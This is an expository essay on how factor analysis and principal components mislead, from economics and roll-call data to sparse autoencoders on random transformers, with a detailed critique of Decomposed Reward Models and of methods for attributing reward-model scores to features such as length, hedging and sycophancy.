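The economist Harald Uhlig found this effect in 2009, before there was a theory of it. Other economists had extracted factors from 245 quarterly series. Uhlig generated unrelated series that were about as persistent, meaning that each value stayed close to the one before, and extracted factors from those. The share of the variation these factors explained was so close to the original result that Uhlig at first suspected a coding error. The original factors may still have been real, but the share of the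 variation they explained is not evidence that they were.

The series need not be pure random walks. In a later article, Onatski and Wang prove a similar result for series that are slowly pulled back towards an average, and illustrate it with series that rarely switch between two values. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) mixes drifting and stable series that are all unrelated. With 100 series and 100 periods, three components seemed to explain 38 percent of the variance. When the researchers analysed only the cyclical part of each series, a standard criterion correctly found no factors, but it needed at least 600 periods to do so.

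Onatski and Wang advise researchers to always compare an analysis of the values with an analysis of the changes from one period to the next. The changes in a random walk are independent steps, so the spurious waves disappear in the second analysis. Parallel analysis would not have caught the problem, because its random data do not drift, and shuffling the values within each series would fail for the same reason. Uhlig's comparison worked because the artificial series kept the persistence of the real ones and lacked only the connections between them.

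### One scale, several components

An analysis can also find more dimensions than the data have. Suppose a set of hidden states varies only in the quality of the response, on a scale from 1 to 5. The network represents quality with four features that switch on one after another, at levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. With one response at each level, the principal components are:

| Quality | Hidden state | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
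|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.97 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.60 | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.37 |
| 5 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| Share of variance | | 65% | 18% | 10% |

The first component ranks the responses by quality. The second has the best and worst responses at one end and the average one at the other, and an analyst might call it "boldness" or "divides opinion". The components are uncorrelated, so they look like separate qualities, although each depends only on a response's position on a single scale. If the score rises evenly with quality, as it does for w = (1, 1, 1, 1), the second component doesn't affect the score.

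The extra components arise because the points can't lie on a straight line. Each response is a distance of 1 from the next, so the four steps from worst to best add up to 4. But the worst and best differ by 1 on each of four features, so the direct distance between them is only √4 = 2. The path must therefore bend, which requires extra dimensions.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed this effect for many points spaced evenly along a line. They set the dissimilarity of two points to 1 − exp(−d), where d is their distance along the line. This measure is accurate for close neighbours but understates the differences between distant points. If x is a point's position between 0 and 1, the first two components are approximately

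sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. The curves resemble Onatski and Wang's waves for a similar reason, since in both cases neighbours in some order (here position, there time) are alike and distant points are not. The difference is that a horseshoe reflects one real dimension, whereas the waves reflect nothing that the series share.

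Diaconis and colleagues first noticed the shape in the 2005 votes of the US House of Representatives. They compared each pair of 401 members by the share of 669 votes on which the two disagreed. The first component separated the parties. The second and third were much weaker, and together the three arranged the members in two horseshoes, one for each party. A model with two separate parties and a single ordering within each produces the same picture, though an analyst could have taken the three components for three political dimensions.

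Even the ordering matched ideology only approximately, because it reflected who voted with whom. It mostly agreed with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that scores members on 20 important votes. But two Republicans whom the group rated equally liberal, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, came 248th and 373rd in the ordering. Each had taken the liberal side on three of the 20 votes, but never on the same one.

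Horseshoes are common in other fields too, such as ecology, where they appear when the mix of species changes gradually with altitude or distance from water. A simple check is to plot the components against each other. If the points follow a curve, one ordering may be enough to explain them, though the curve may be hard to see when the data are noisy or involve several scales at once.

### Naming the dimensions of metal boxes

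Factors can also mislead when the data are accurate and contain real structure. *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) shows this with a fictional analyst, Tom Swift, who has to classify 63 metal boxes. Swift's staff measure 11 properties of each box. Five of these (length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound) determine the other six, which include volume, weight and surface area.

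Swift keeps the three components with eigenvalues above 1 and rotates them. They explain 90.7 percent of the variance, and Swift calls them compactness, intensity and shortness. Intensity combines density with cost per pound, which are different properties but may well have been correlated in this sample, because the boxes were made of only nine metals, one of them gold. Adding nine properties of the metals, such as hardness and melting point, produces five factors that explain almost 90 percent of the variance. Swift names them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

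In *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, Preacher and MacCallum (2003) blame Swift's choices and argue that factor analysis can give clear and meaningful results when used carefully. They reproduced the three components with similar data and identified six faults in the procedure. For instance, Swift relied on Kaiser's rule and forced the factors to be uncorrelated, although width and thickness had a correlation of 0.60 in 10,000 boxes that Preacher and MacCallum generated by Armstrong's recipe. Swift also treated each measurement as a weighted sum of the factors, but volume is a product of three dimensions.

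Their criticisms are sound but don't fully answer Armstrong, because nothing in Swift's results indicated a problem. When Swift kept four components, three matched thickness, length and width quite well. Armstrong points out that this solution looks reasonable to readers because they know the answer, and that Swift would have had no reason to prefer it.

Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the interpretation of factor analysis*, give another example of results that look meaningful but are worthless. They also surveyed 46 recent papers from six journals and found that two thirds reported no measure of whether their factors were reliable. They recommend repeating the analysis on separate halves of the sample, comparing it with simulated data, and specifying the expected factors in advance, which also protects against hindsight bias.

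### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders raise the same question on a larger scale, because language models now name their entries and test the names automatically. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether high scores on such tests show that a network has learned something. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the internal vectors of five versions of each:

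- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every word vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice

They sampled 100 entries from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B described each entry from the texts that activated it. Then it read passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activate the entry. The score is an AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

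For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with noise in place of words scored close to 0.5. The autoencoders also rebuilt the vectors of randomised networks about as well as those of trained ones. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results in the models where the researchers tried it.

The examples suggest why. In one untrained network, an entry responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes or people. A random network turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find entries that detect single words. These entries are easy to describe and reflect real features of the text, but the network didn't learn them. Some descriptions were also wrong. An entry in a randomised network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and Llama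 described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

A measure of how many different words activate an entry did separate the networks. If pₜ is the share of an entry's activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

−Σ pₜ log pₜ

Entropy is 0 for an entry that responds to a single token, and log 8 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, it increased from the early layers to the later ones, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas, while in the randomised models it stayed low. High entropy alone is not enough to show abstraction, because the version with noise in place of words had high entropy throughout. But in the largest model, only the trained version had entries that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions well.

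Another common measure is how well the model still predicts text when the rebuilt vectors replace the originals. It can't be used for the comparison, because a random network predicts text badly with either set of vectors.

Earlier work had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues reported that description scores distinguished the two in networks with a single layer. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for randomised versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words, so even a random network preserves them. They also found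 that a small random network made its inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

The results cover one family of models, one collection of text and one model that wrote the descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders learn something from trained networks, not that autoencoders learn nothing from them. Researchers have continued to test autoencoders against random alternatives, for example in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

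### Which of these effects occur in reward models?

The strongest evidence is for factors that reflect noise. On the Community Alignment data, the personalised reward model LoRe predicted its training choices almost perfectly but predicted new ones poorly, so its factors had captured many chance patterns in the training choices.

Noise must also affect the principal components of any finite set of hidden states. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 hidden-state differences with 4,096 coordinates each. If the coordinates were unrelated and equally variable, the formula for noise eigenvalues would put them between 0.13 and 2.69 times the average variance, so a first component with 2.5 times the average variance would not be evidence of structure. But the coordinates of real hidden states are correlated for many reasons, so a component above this range may still be unrelated to preference.

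Features found in preference data have also been given misleading names. For example, Movva and colleagues found two conflicting features for detailed explanations in the Reddit comparisons. Those names misdescribe the data a reward model learns from, and similar errors are likely when a language model names the features of an autoencoder trained on the reward model itself.

The untrained-network result comes from language models. It probably also holds for reward models, since a reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer, and the method of describing and testing entries is the same. A randomised network would show which entries need no training. For an auditor interested in preferences, the language model that the reward model was trained from is a stricter comparison, because an entry already present there did not come from the annotators' choices. Those choices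 may still have determined how much the entry affects the score.

Spurious trends and horseshoes are plausible in reward models, but the evidence for them comes from other fields. Trends are unlikely to matter if an analyst uses one hidden state per response and the responses are unrelated. They could matter in an analysis of successive tokens within a response, or of many features tracked during training, where unrelated features that drift would seem to share a few causes. Horseshoes could arise if a reward model represents quality with features that switch on at different levels, as in the example with four features. An analyst could check for one by plotting the second component against the score. If the best and worst responses are at one end of the second component and the average ones are at the other, the component may be part of the quality scale and not a separate preference.

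## What do the principal components of preference data show?

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, by Luo, Yang and colleagues, proposes Decomposed Reward Models, which treat every principal component as a separate preference. The method is meant to recover many preferences from ordinary comparisons, without collecting separate ratings for qualities such as humor or safety. It has all the old problems of factor analysis. The axes are one choice among many, the leading component depends on which responses the dataset pairs together, and some of the evidence for what the components mean comes from picking the best of many candidates.

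### From comparisons to heads

The method starts with a network whose weights stay fixed. For each comparison, it takes the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and the rejected response:

z = h⁺ − h⁻

Luo and colleagues computed these differences for 550,000 comparisons, including human judgments from HH-RLHF and GPT models' judgments from the UltraFeedback dataset. They then found the principal components of the differences. Gemma 2B's hidden states have 2,048 coordinates, so there are 2,048 components. Each component v can serve as a reward direction that scores a response as v · h. Luo and colleagues call these directions heads and number them from 0 in order of variance.

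A principal component has no natural sign, since v and −v describe the same axis. *EasySteer* (2025), a framework for changing a language model's behaviour by adding directions to its hidden states, reverses a component if the examples labelled positive score lower on average than those labelled negative. Luo and colleagues keep both directions of each component, so 50 components give 100 heads, and use each user's choices to decide between them.

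A new user supplies a few comparisons, five in one test and fifteen in another. If Lᵢ is the average of −ln σ(vᵢ · z) over these comparisons, head i gets the weight

kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

and the user's personal reward direction is Σ kᵢvᵢ. Suppose a component has an average loss of 0.4 and its reverse has 1.1. The component then gets twice the weight of its reverse, and because the two point in opposite directions, a third of their combined weight is left after they cancel.

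*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) introduced this rule for a network with many trained heads. Its version counts wrong predictions, because a single odd example can make the logarithmic loss very large. In one test, accuracy after ten examples was 71.3 percent with error counts and 62.3 percent with the logarithmic loss. Luo and colleagues use the logarithmic loss, but they first rescale the hidden states to limit this problem.

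### Would different choices give different components?

Luo and colleagues do not ask what would happen to the components if people had chosen differently, but a line of algebra gives the answer. Reversing one choice turns z into −z. Without centring, the components are the eigenvectors of S, the average of zzᵀ over all comparisons, and

(−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ

So S stays the same however many choices we reverse. Real choices, reversed choices and random choices all produce the same components with the same variances. The components depend only on which responses the dataset pairs together and on how the network represents them.

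In practice Luo and colleagues used the default settings of scikit-learn, a software library, which subtract the mean difference m before finding the components. The matrix is then

Σ = S − mmᵀ

and people's choices affect it only through m. Reversing every choice turns m into −m, which leaves mmᵀ unchanged, so two populations with exactly opposite tastes still get the same components. Random choices would make m almost zero and Σ almost equal to S.

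Centring also removes some of the information an analyst wants, because m is the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. Suppose half of the differences are (3, 1) and half are (−3, 1). People always choose the response with more of the second feature and ignore the first. The mean is (0, 1), so after centring the differences are (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The first component has a variance of 9 but predicts choices no better than chance. The second component predicts every choice but comes last because its variance is zero.

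*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes an even simpler case, in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean of the differences is exactly that vector, but the first principal component is undefined because the differences do not vary. Real preferences are much noisier. If a direction ranks 73 percent of pairs correctly and the differences along it are normally distributed, subtracting the mean removes about 27 percent of their average square. This can lower a component's rank by variance without hiding it completely.

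At best, then, the components describe measurable preferences, not expressed ones.

### A sign in the derivation

Luo and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect preferences in the leading components. They consider a reward direction w that maximises

average of ln σ(w · z) − λ‖w‖²

and assume that z has a mean of zero. At the maximum, the slope is zero:

average of (1 − σ(w · z))z − 2λw = 0

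For small t, the derivation replaces 1 − σ(t) with ½ + ct, where c is an unspecified constant. The condition then becomes Σw = (2λ/c)w, the equation that defines a principal component.

Working out the constant changes the conclusion. Near zero, the logistic function σ(t) is about ½ + t/4, so 1 − σ(t) is about ½ − t/4. This makes c = −¼, and the condition becomes Σw = −8λw. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. The same result holds without the approximation, because the objective is concave and its slope at w = 0 is half the mean of z, which is zero by assumption. If chosen and rejected responses have the same hidden state on average, the best linear score under this objective does not depend on the hidden state.

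Luo and colleagues also state the problem with w fixed at length 1, which rules out zero. For small values of w · z, the average of ln σ(w · z) is then about

−ln 2 − wᵀΣw/8

The objective is largest when the variance along w is smallest, so the optimum is the last principal component, not the first. The paper cautions that the link between preference learning and principal components is approximate, but approximation doesn't explain the sign, which reverses the link.

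Real preference data have a mean that is not zero, a case their derivation leaves out. Using the same approximation, we get

(Σ + 8λI)w = (2 − m · w)m

where I is the identity matrix. The right-hand side is a multiple of m, so the weight of w on component k is proportional to

mₖ / (sₖ² + 8λ)

where mₖ is the mean difference along that component and sₖ² is its variance. The variance is in the denominator. If two components have the same mean difference and variances of 9 and 1, the second gets nine times as much weight when the penalty is negligible. When the penalty is very strong, w simply points along m.

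*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) names both extremes. The direction m is the difference of means, the most common way to build a steering vector for a language model. The solution with little penalty is a paired version of Fisher's criterion, which is used to find a direction that separates two groups while keeping the spread within each group small. Neither favours a component for having high variance.

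### Why the first head works anyway

Head 0 still predicted preferences well. Luo and colleagues tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, with two reward models as the fixed networks. It ranked 73.5 percent of pairs correctly with Gemma 2B and 86.9 percent with Llama 3 8B, compared with 73.3 and 86.2 percent for an ordinary reward direction trained on the same comparisons and hidden states. Luo and colleagues take head 0's performance as support for their theory.

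A more likely explanation is that the choices had already shaped the hidden states. Training can lower a reward model's loss by moving the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses further apart along w. After enough training, the direction in which responses differ most may therefore be close to w, and principal component analysis would then find it without using the labels.

Luo and colleagues cite *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) as the source of both reward models. Yang's team published two Gemma 2B versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One is a basic version, and the other, *GRM-Gemma-2B-sftreg*, also keeps its ability to write text. The descriptions of both name the same preference dataset that Luo and colleagues later decomposed. The network had therefore already learned from these labels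 when Luo and colleagues computed the components from its hidden states.

Reward training changes the hidden states a great deal. When Yang and colleagues kept Gemma 2B frozen and trained only a small classifier on top, the classifier correctly predicted 63.8 percent of held-out comparisons. Training the network as well raised this to 72.1 percent. To find out whether the first component follows preference without reward training, an analyst would have to test a network that has had none. Luo and colleagues used an instruction-tuned language model, Gemma 2 9B, in a later experiment, but they report results for individual heads only on the two reward models.

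### The best of a hundred heads

The evidence that particular heads capture humor or creativity comes from a dataset in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two good responses and two criteria that favour opposite responses. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of nutritional and historical facts and the other is discussion of the effect on the food industry. People who checked 100 examples agreed with 97 percent of the labels. Each pair appears once under each criterion, so a model that isn't given the criterion can get only about half right. The nine models tested this way scored between 49 and 52 percent.

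Luo and colleagues took five kinds of criterion with more than 80 examples each, scored 100 heads on every kind, and reported the best score for each. A fixed direction can score far above 50% within the humor examples, because the correct answer there is always the response that better meets a criterion about humor. The table adds the safety questions from RewardBench and gives the best head's number in brackets.

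| Quality | Gemma 2B, trained direction | Gemma 2B, best head | Llama 3 8B, trained direction | Llama 3 8B, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 (9, 26) | 0.719 | 0.899 (10) |
| Narrative | 0.662 | 0.825 (12) | 0.838 | 0.912 (5) |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 (12) | 0.875 | 0.981 (37) |
| Scientific rigor | 0.881 | 0.881 (34) | 0.940 | 0.964 (0) |
| Humor | 0.690 | 0.964 (9) | 0.893 | 0.952 (7, 37) |
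| Safety | 0.759 | 0.745 (0, 8) | 0.868 | 0.886 (0) |

The comparison between columns favors the heads, because each quality was tested with one trained direction but a hundred heads. If every head's choices were random, its accuracy on 80 examples would have a standard deviation of 0.056. The best of 100 independent heads would then score about 0.64, which is 2.5 standard deviations above one half. Using 50 directions and their reverses gives almost the same figure. The best Gemma heads score between 0.80 and 0.96 on the five qualities from Pitis and colleagues, so this kind of luck can't explain their scores.

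But a meaningless direction doesn't toss a coin for each pair. Funny responses by the same writer resemble one another, so the differences between the funnier response and its rival have a large part in common. A direction that happens to agree with this common part ranks most of the humor pairs correctly, and one that happens to oppose it ranks most of them wrongly. Suppose the average difference is half as long as a typical pair's deviation from it, and the deviations are spread over many dimensions. A random direction then has an accuracy of

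Φ(g/2)

where g is a standard normal number and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Typical random directions would score around 0.63 or 0.37, but the best of 100 would reach about 0.89. Random directions are therefore a fairer null comparison than coin flips, and a head that scores 0.83 on narrative may be no better than the luckiest of them. Luo and colleagues do not report the best single random direction for any quality.

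The table also only weakly supports the existence of a safety head. With Gemma, the two best heads for safety did slightly worse than the ordinary trained direction. With Llama, head 0 was best for safety, but it also came first for chat, reasoning and scientific rigor, so it looks more like a general measure of quality.

### Random heads in the adaptation test

Luo and colleagues did use random directions in their second experiment, which tested how well the heads adapt to a new preference. They generated 100 random directions, scaled them to length 1, and weighted them with the same rule and the same number of examples as the principal components. They drew the coordinates from either a uniform or a Gaussian distribution, but tried only the uniform version on Gemma 2 9B.

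| Test and network | Trained direction | Random, uniform | Random, Gaussian | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five qualities, Gemma 2B | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| Five qualities, Llama 3 8B | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Five qualities, Gemma 2 9B | 0.746 | 0.630 | | 0.796 |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| RewardBench, Llama 3 8B | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
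| RewardBench, Gemma 2 9B | 0.759 | 0.770 | | 0.830 |

In the first row, the components improve on the trained direction by 0.186, and uniform random directions improve on it by 0.134, or 72 percent as much. Most of the gain evidently came from fitting weights to five examples of the quality in question, which were not used to train the trained direction. With Llama, however, one set of random directions did worse than the trained direction on the five qualities, and the other achieved about a third of the components' gain. With Gemma 2 9B, the components beat the trained direction, while random directions fell well below it.

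Luo and colleagues write that on Gemma 2 9B their method outperforms the trained direction by 7.8 percent on RewardBench and 26 percent on the five qualities. By their own figures, the gains over the trained direction are 9.4 and 6.7 percent. The 7.8 and 26 percent they report match the gains over random directions.

On safety, uniform random directions had a higher average than the components with both the Gemma 2B reward model (0.800 against 0.783) and the Llama reward model (0.903 against 0.885). These gaps are smaller than the variation between different sets of adaptation examples, so they don't prove that random directions are better. On Gemma 2 9B, the components had the higher average (0.786 against 0.753).

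The gap between the two kinds of random direction in the first row is unexpected, because in 2,048 dimensions, scaled vectors with uniform or Gaussian coordinates should behave almost identically if both distributions are centred on zero. Either one set of 100 directions did better by chance, or the uniform numbers were all positive, which would make the directions point roughly the same way. The standard deviations Luo and colleagues report come from repeating the test with 20 sets of adaptation examples. Redrawing the random directions many times would show how much of the components' lead could be due to chance.

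Another baseline, an ensemble of 100 trained heads like the one in Lee and colleagues' study, barely improved on the single trained direction. Its standard deviation was 0.000 for every quality, so changing the adaptation examples made no difference. Lee and colleagues warn that this happens when all the heads in an ensemble learn the same function. In their own experiments, the heads stayed different enough for reweighting to help. The comparison therefore shows only that the components did better than an ensemble that had failed.

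### A basis for adaptation

The components had the highest average in all six rows, which makes them useful for building personal reward models. The leading components separate the largest differences between responses, which a random direction would mix with all the others, so a few examples can raise the weight of one without raising the rest. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 15 examples on RewardBench and at about 100 heads. With three examples, the results were unstable and fewer heads sometimes did better.

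Once the network has been trained, finding the components does not require the 550,000 labels. The label-swap argument implies that a developer could ignore the choices, subtract the two hidden states in either order, and get almost the same components. The information about preference would come from each user's own examples. Shuffling the labels and repeating the adaptation test would check this, and the scores should hardly change.

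The grounds for naming the heads are much weaker. Gemma's head 9 was the best for both humor and user-friendliness, and its head 12 was the best for both narrative and creativity. In Llama, head 37 was the best for creativity and tied for the best on humor. An analyst who had tested only one of these qualities would have named the head after that quality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, repeats the claim that the method splits a reward into interpretable components, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine each head to identify what it responds to. Movva and colleagues found reliable descriptions for only a few of the principal components in their data.

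Successful adaptation isn't evidence for these particular axes either, because with freely chosen weights, any rotation of the 50 components could produce the same personal reward directions. The same caution applies to the map of tastes that Luo and colleagues derived from the heads by fitting weights for each quality and correlating them. Narrative correlated at about 0.87 with both humor and creativity, while scientific rigor correlated at −0.35 with narrative, which they took as a sign that rigor may conflict with other human preferences. But the examples for all of these qualities came from GPT-4 Turbo. If it tends to write funny answers as stories and rigorous ones as dry lists of facts, the weights will show the same pattern whatever people want.

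## Does a feature that explains a reward score also cause it?

If the funny answers in a dataset are usually stories, humor and storytelling will both accompany high scores, even if the reward model responds to only one of them. Writing the score as a sum of parts does not fully solve this problem. It helps to keep three claims apart:

- The feature correlates with the score, so responses that have more of it tend to score higher.
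- The feature contributes to the score, so its term in the sum is large.
- The feature causes the score, so changing it and nothing else changes the score.

A component's contribution to the score can differ completely from its causal effect on the score. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to any response that contains an apology. An early component detects the apology but writes its signal in a direction perpendicular to w. A late component reads the signal and adds 2 points along w. A backup component adds the 2 points only if the late one hasn't.

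| Component | Contribution to the score | Drop in score if we remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Early detector | 0 | 2 |
| Late component | 2 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 |

The sum attributes the entire effect to the late component, but that component isn't necessary to the reward model. The whole effect depends on the early detector, which contributes nothing to the sum.

### Contributions and swaps in two reward models

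Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for taking reward models apart, compared contributions with effects in practice. If h₀ is the initial word vector, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs that the attention and feedforward parts of layer l add to the running total, the score, apart from the final rescaling, is

r = w · h₀ + Σ (w · aₗ + w · mₗ) + b

A network with 32 layers has 64 such outputs. Multiplying the running total by w after each layer also shows where the score gap between two responses develops.

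Nadaf applied this to two 8-billion-parameter reward models, ArmoRM and one from Skywork, using about 695 pairs from RewardBench. In the Skywork model, the gap reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier, on average between 64 and 78 percent of the way through, and the location varied more from pair to pair. Because ArmoRM's reward direction depends on the prompt, Nadaf used the average of its 19 output directions, so the ArmoRM figures only approximate how its score develops.

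The largest contributions came from the end of the network. In both models, the last feedforward layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

Nadaf measured effects by swapping activations. For one pair of each kind, the library replaced one component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected response, then recomputed the score through the rest of the network. Nadaf did this for all 64 components and ranked them twice, once by the size of their contribution and once by the size of their effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly.

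| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three feedforward parts had the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but swapping them had almost no effect. Swapping the first two feedforward parts (30.31 and 11.53 points) and the first attention part (6.09) had the largest effects. On the correctness pair, the largest effects came from swapping attention parts nearer the middle of the network.

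Nadaf explains that other paths can compensate for a late component, whereas nothing later can make up for the loss of an early one. This can't apply to the last component, because only the rescaling comes after it. Another possible reason is that the library swaps outputs only up to the length of the shorter response. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the preferred response keeps its own output. The score depends only on the last layer's output at that token, so swapping the last feedforward part would have no effect, however much it normally contributes.

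The large early effects are also hard to interpret. The two responses in a helpfulness pair differed by an average of 6.4 points, so a swap that changed the score by 30 points probably did more than make a good response look like a bad one. Swapping position by position mixes information about different words, and the result may not resemble any real text. The experiment illustrates that contributions and swap effects can disagree, but three pairs per model are too few to show how often contributions mislead.

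Nadaf's tests for particular biases are even smaller. They use three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and sycophancy, and one for repetition. The Skywork model seemed to penalise a confident tone and ArmoRM seemed to reward it, but two pairs are too few to tell. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per bias.

Another test added a direction v for a concept, such as agreement, to the hidden state and measured the change in score. This is an intervention, but at the last layer, the library's default, its result can be calculated in advance because adding αv changes w · h by α(w · v). In the Skywork model, the change in score per unit was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between v and w for all six concepts, as we would expect if the test only repeated the linear breakdown. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposite concepts, yet their directions raised the score by similar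 amounts. The two directions may share something else, such as better writing in the examples that defined them.

### Rewriting the text

Changing the response itself avoids artificial hidden states, because the network processes a real text from the beginning. The causal effect of an attribute is

E[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

where y₁ and y₀ are versions of the same response with and without the attribute, identical in every other way. Usually only one of them exists, so researchers ask a language model to write the other. The difficulty is that it changes other things too.

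Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They put typos into the reviews that did, and asked GPT-4o to change only the beginning. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. These are the scores for one review:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
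| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, gives the correct effect, zero, because GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both. RATE averages the second comparison over many responses. As the researchers added more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while estimates from a single rewrite, or from comparing the two groups of reviews, moved further away.

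Rewriting twice is certain to work only if unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Typos meet the first condition because GPT-4o corrects them in both directions. But if it added a list whenever it lengthened a response and removed the list whenever it shortened one, the estimate for length would include the effect of the list even after a second rewrite.

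Reber and colleagues estimated how attributes of a response affect its score on several leading reward models. The effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than those found by simply comparing responses with and without each attribute, and the effect of sentiment was larger. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from other properties of long responses. One of the models was built to correct biases in another, and it reduced length bias by less than the simple comparison implied.

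The result still depends on how the rewriter changes the attribute, as with the padded answers Bharadwaj and colleagues used to test length. It can also depend on the direction of the change, since making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower the score more than making an unhelpful answer helpful raises it.

### Removing a direction from the hidden state

An analyst can also leave the text alone and edit the hidden state. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, subtracted the average final hidden state of examples without a feature from that of examples with it, and scaled the result to a length of 1. Calling this direction p, they replaced each hidden state h with

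h − (p · h)p

This changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p), so the effect on any one score again follows from algebra. The experiment can show whether the reward model then makes better choices.

The team tested length with school mathematics problems. Each had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect answer of about 180, and a correct answer that a language model had expanded to about 480. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one.

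| Reward model | Short correct, before | Short correct, after | Long correct, before | Long correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, had succeeded on long answers because of their length, and without that cue it did no better than guessing. The four newer models had the opposite bias, probably because their developers had trained them to resist long answers. Removing the direction largely corrected that bias in three of them and only slightly in the fourth.

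The same method reduced a bias against uncertainty. When a correct answer began with an admission of doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Removing a direction for hedging brought this drop close to zero, but it also weakened a useful preference for direct answers. On mathematics questions that Skywork-Qwen-8B could answer, it had always scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one, but after the removal it did so only 73.6 percent of the time. Removing directions for the position of an answer in a list helped some models and not others.

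Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Fein and colleagues report that no removal made the models significantly worse, but their test allows a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

The method did not work well on sycophancy. On general-knowledge questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B could answer, removing a direction for agreement cut the model's preference for a user's wrong suggestion from 50.0 to 36.2 percent. But on questions it would otherwise get wrong, its preference for a user's correct suggestion fell from 82.6 to 37.2 percent. On mathematics questions, its preference for wrong suggestions rose. The researchers therefore class sycophancy and sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models as complex biases, and length,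 uncertainty and position as simple ones.

However, sycophancy was harder to correct than the length bias. For length, the edit only had to make scores depend less on length, whereas for sycophancy it had to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions while preserving agreement with right ones, which requires knowing which suggestions are right. Removing a single direction for length might also fail if the goal were to penalise padding but still reward useful detail.

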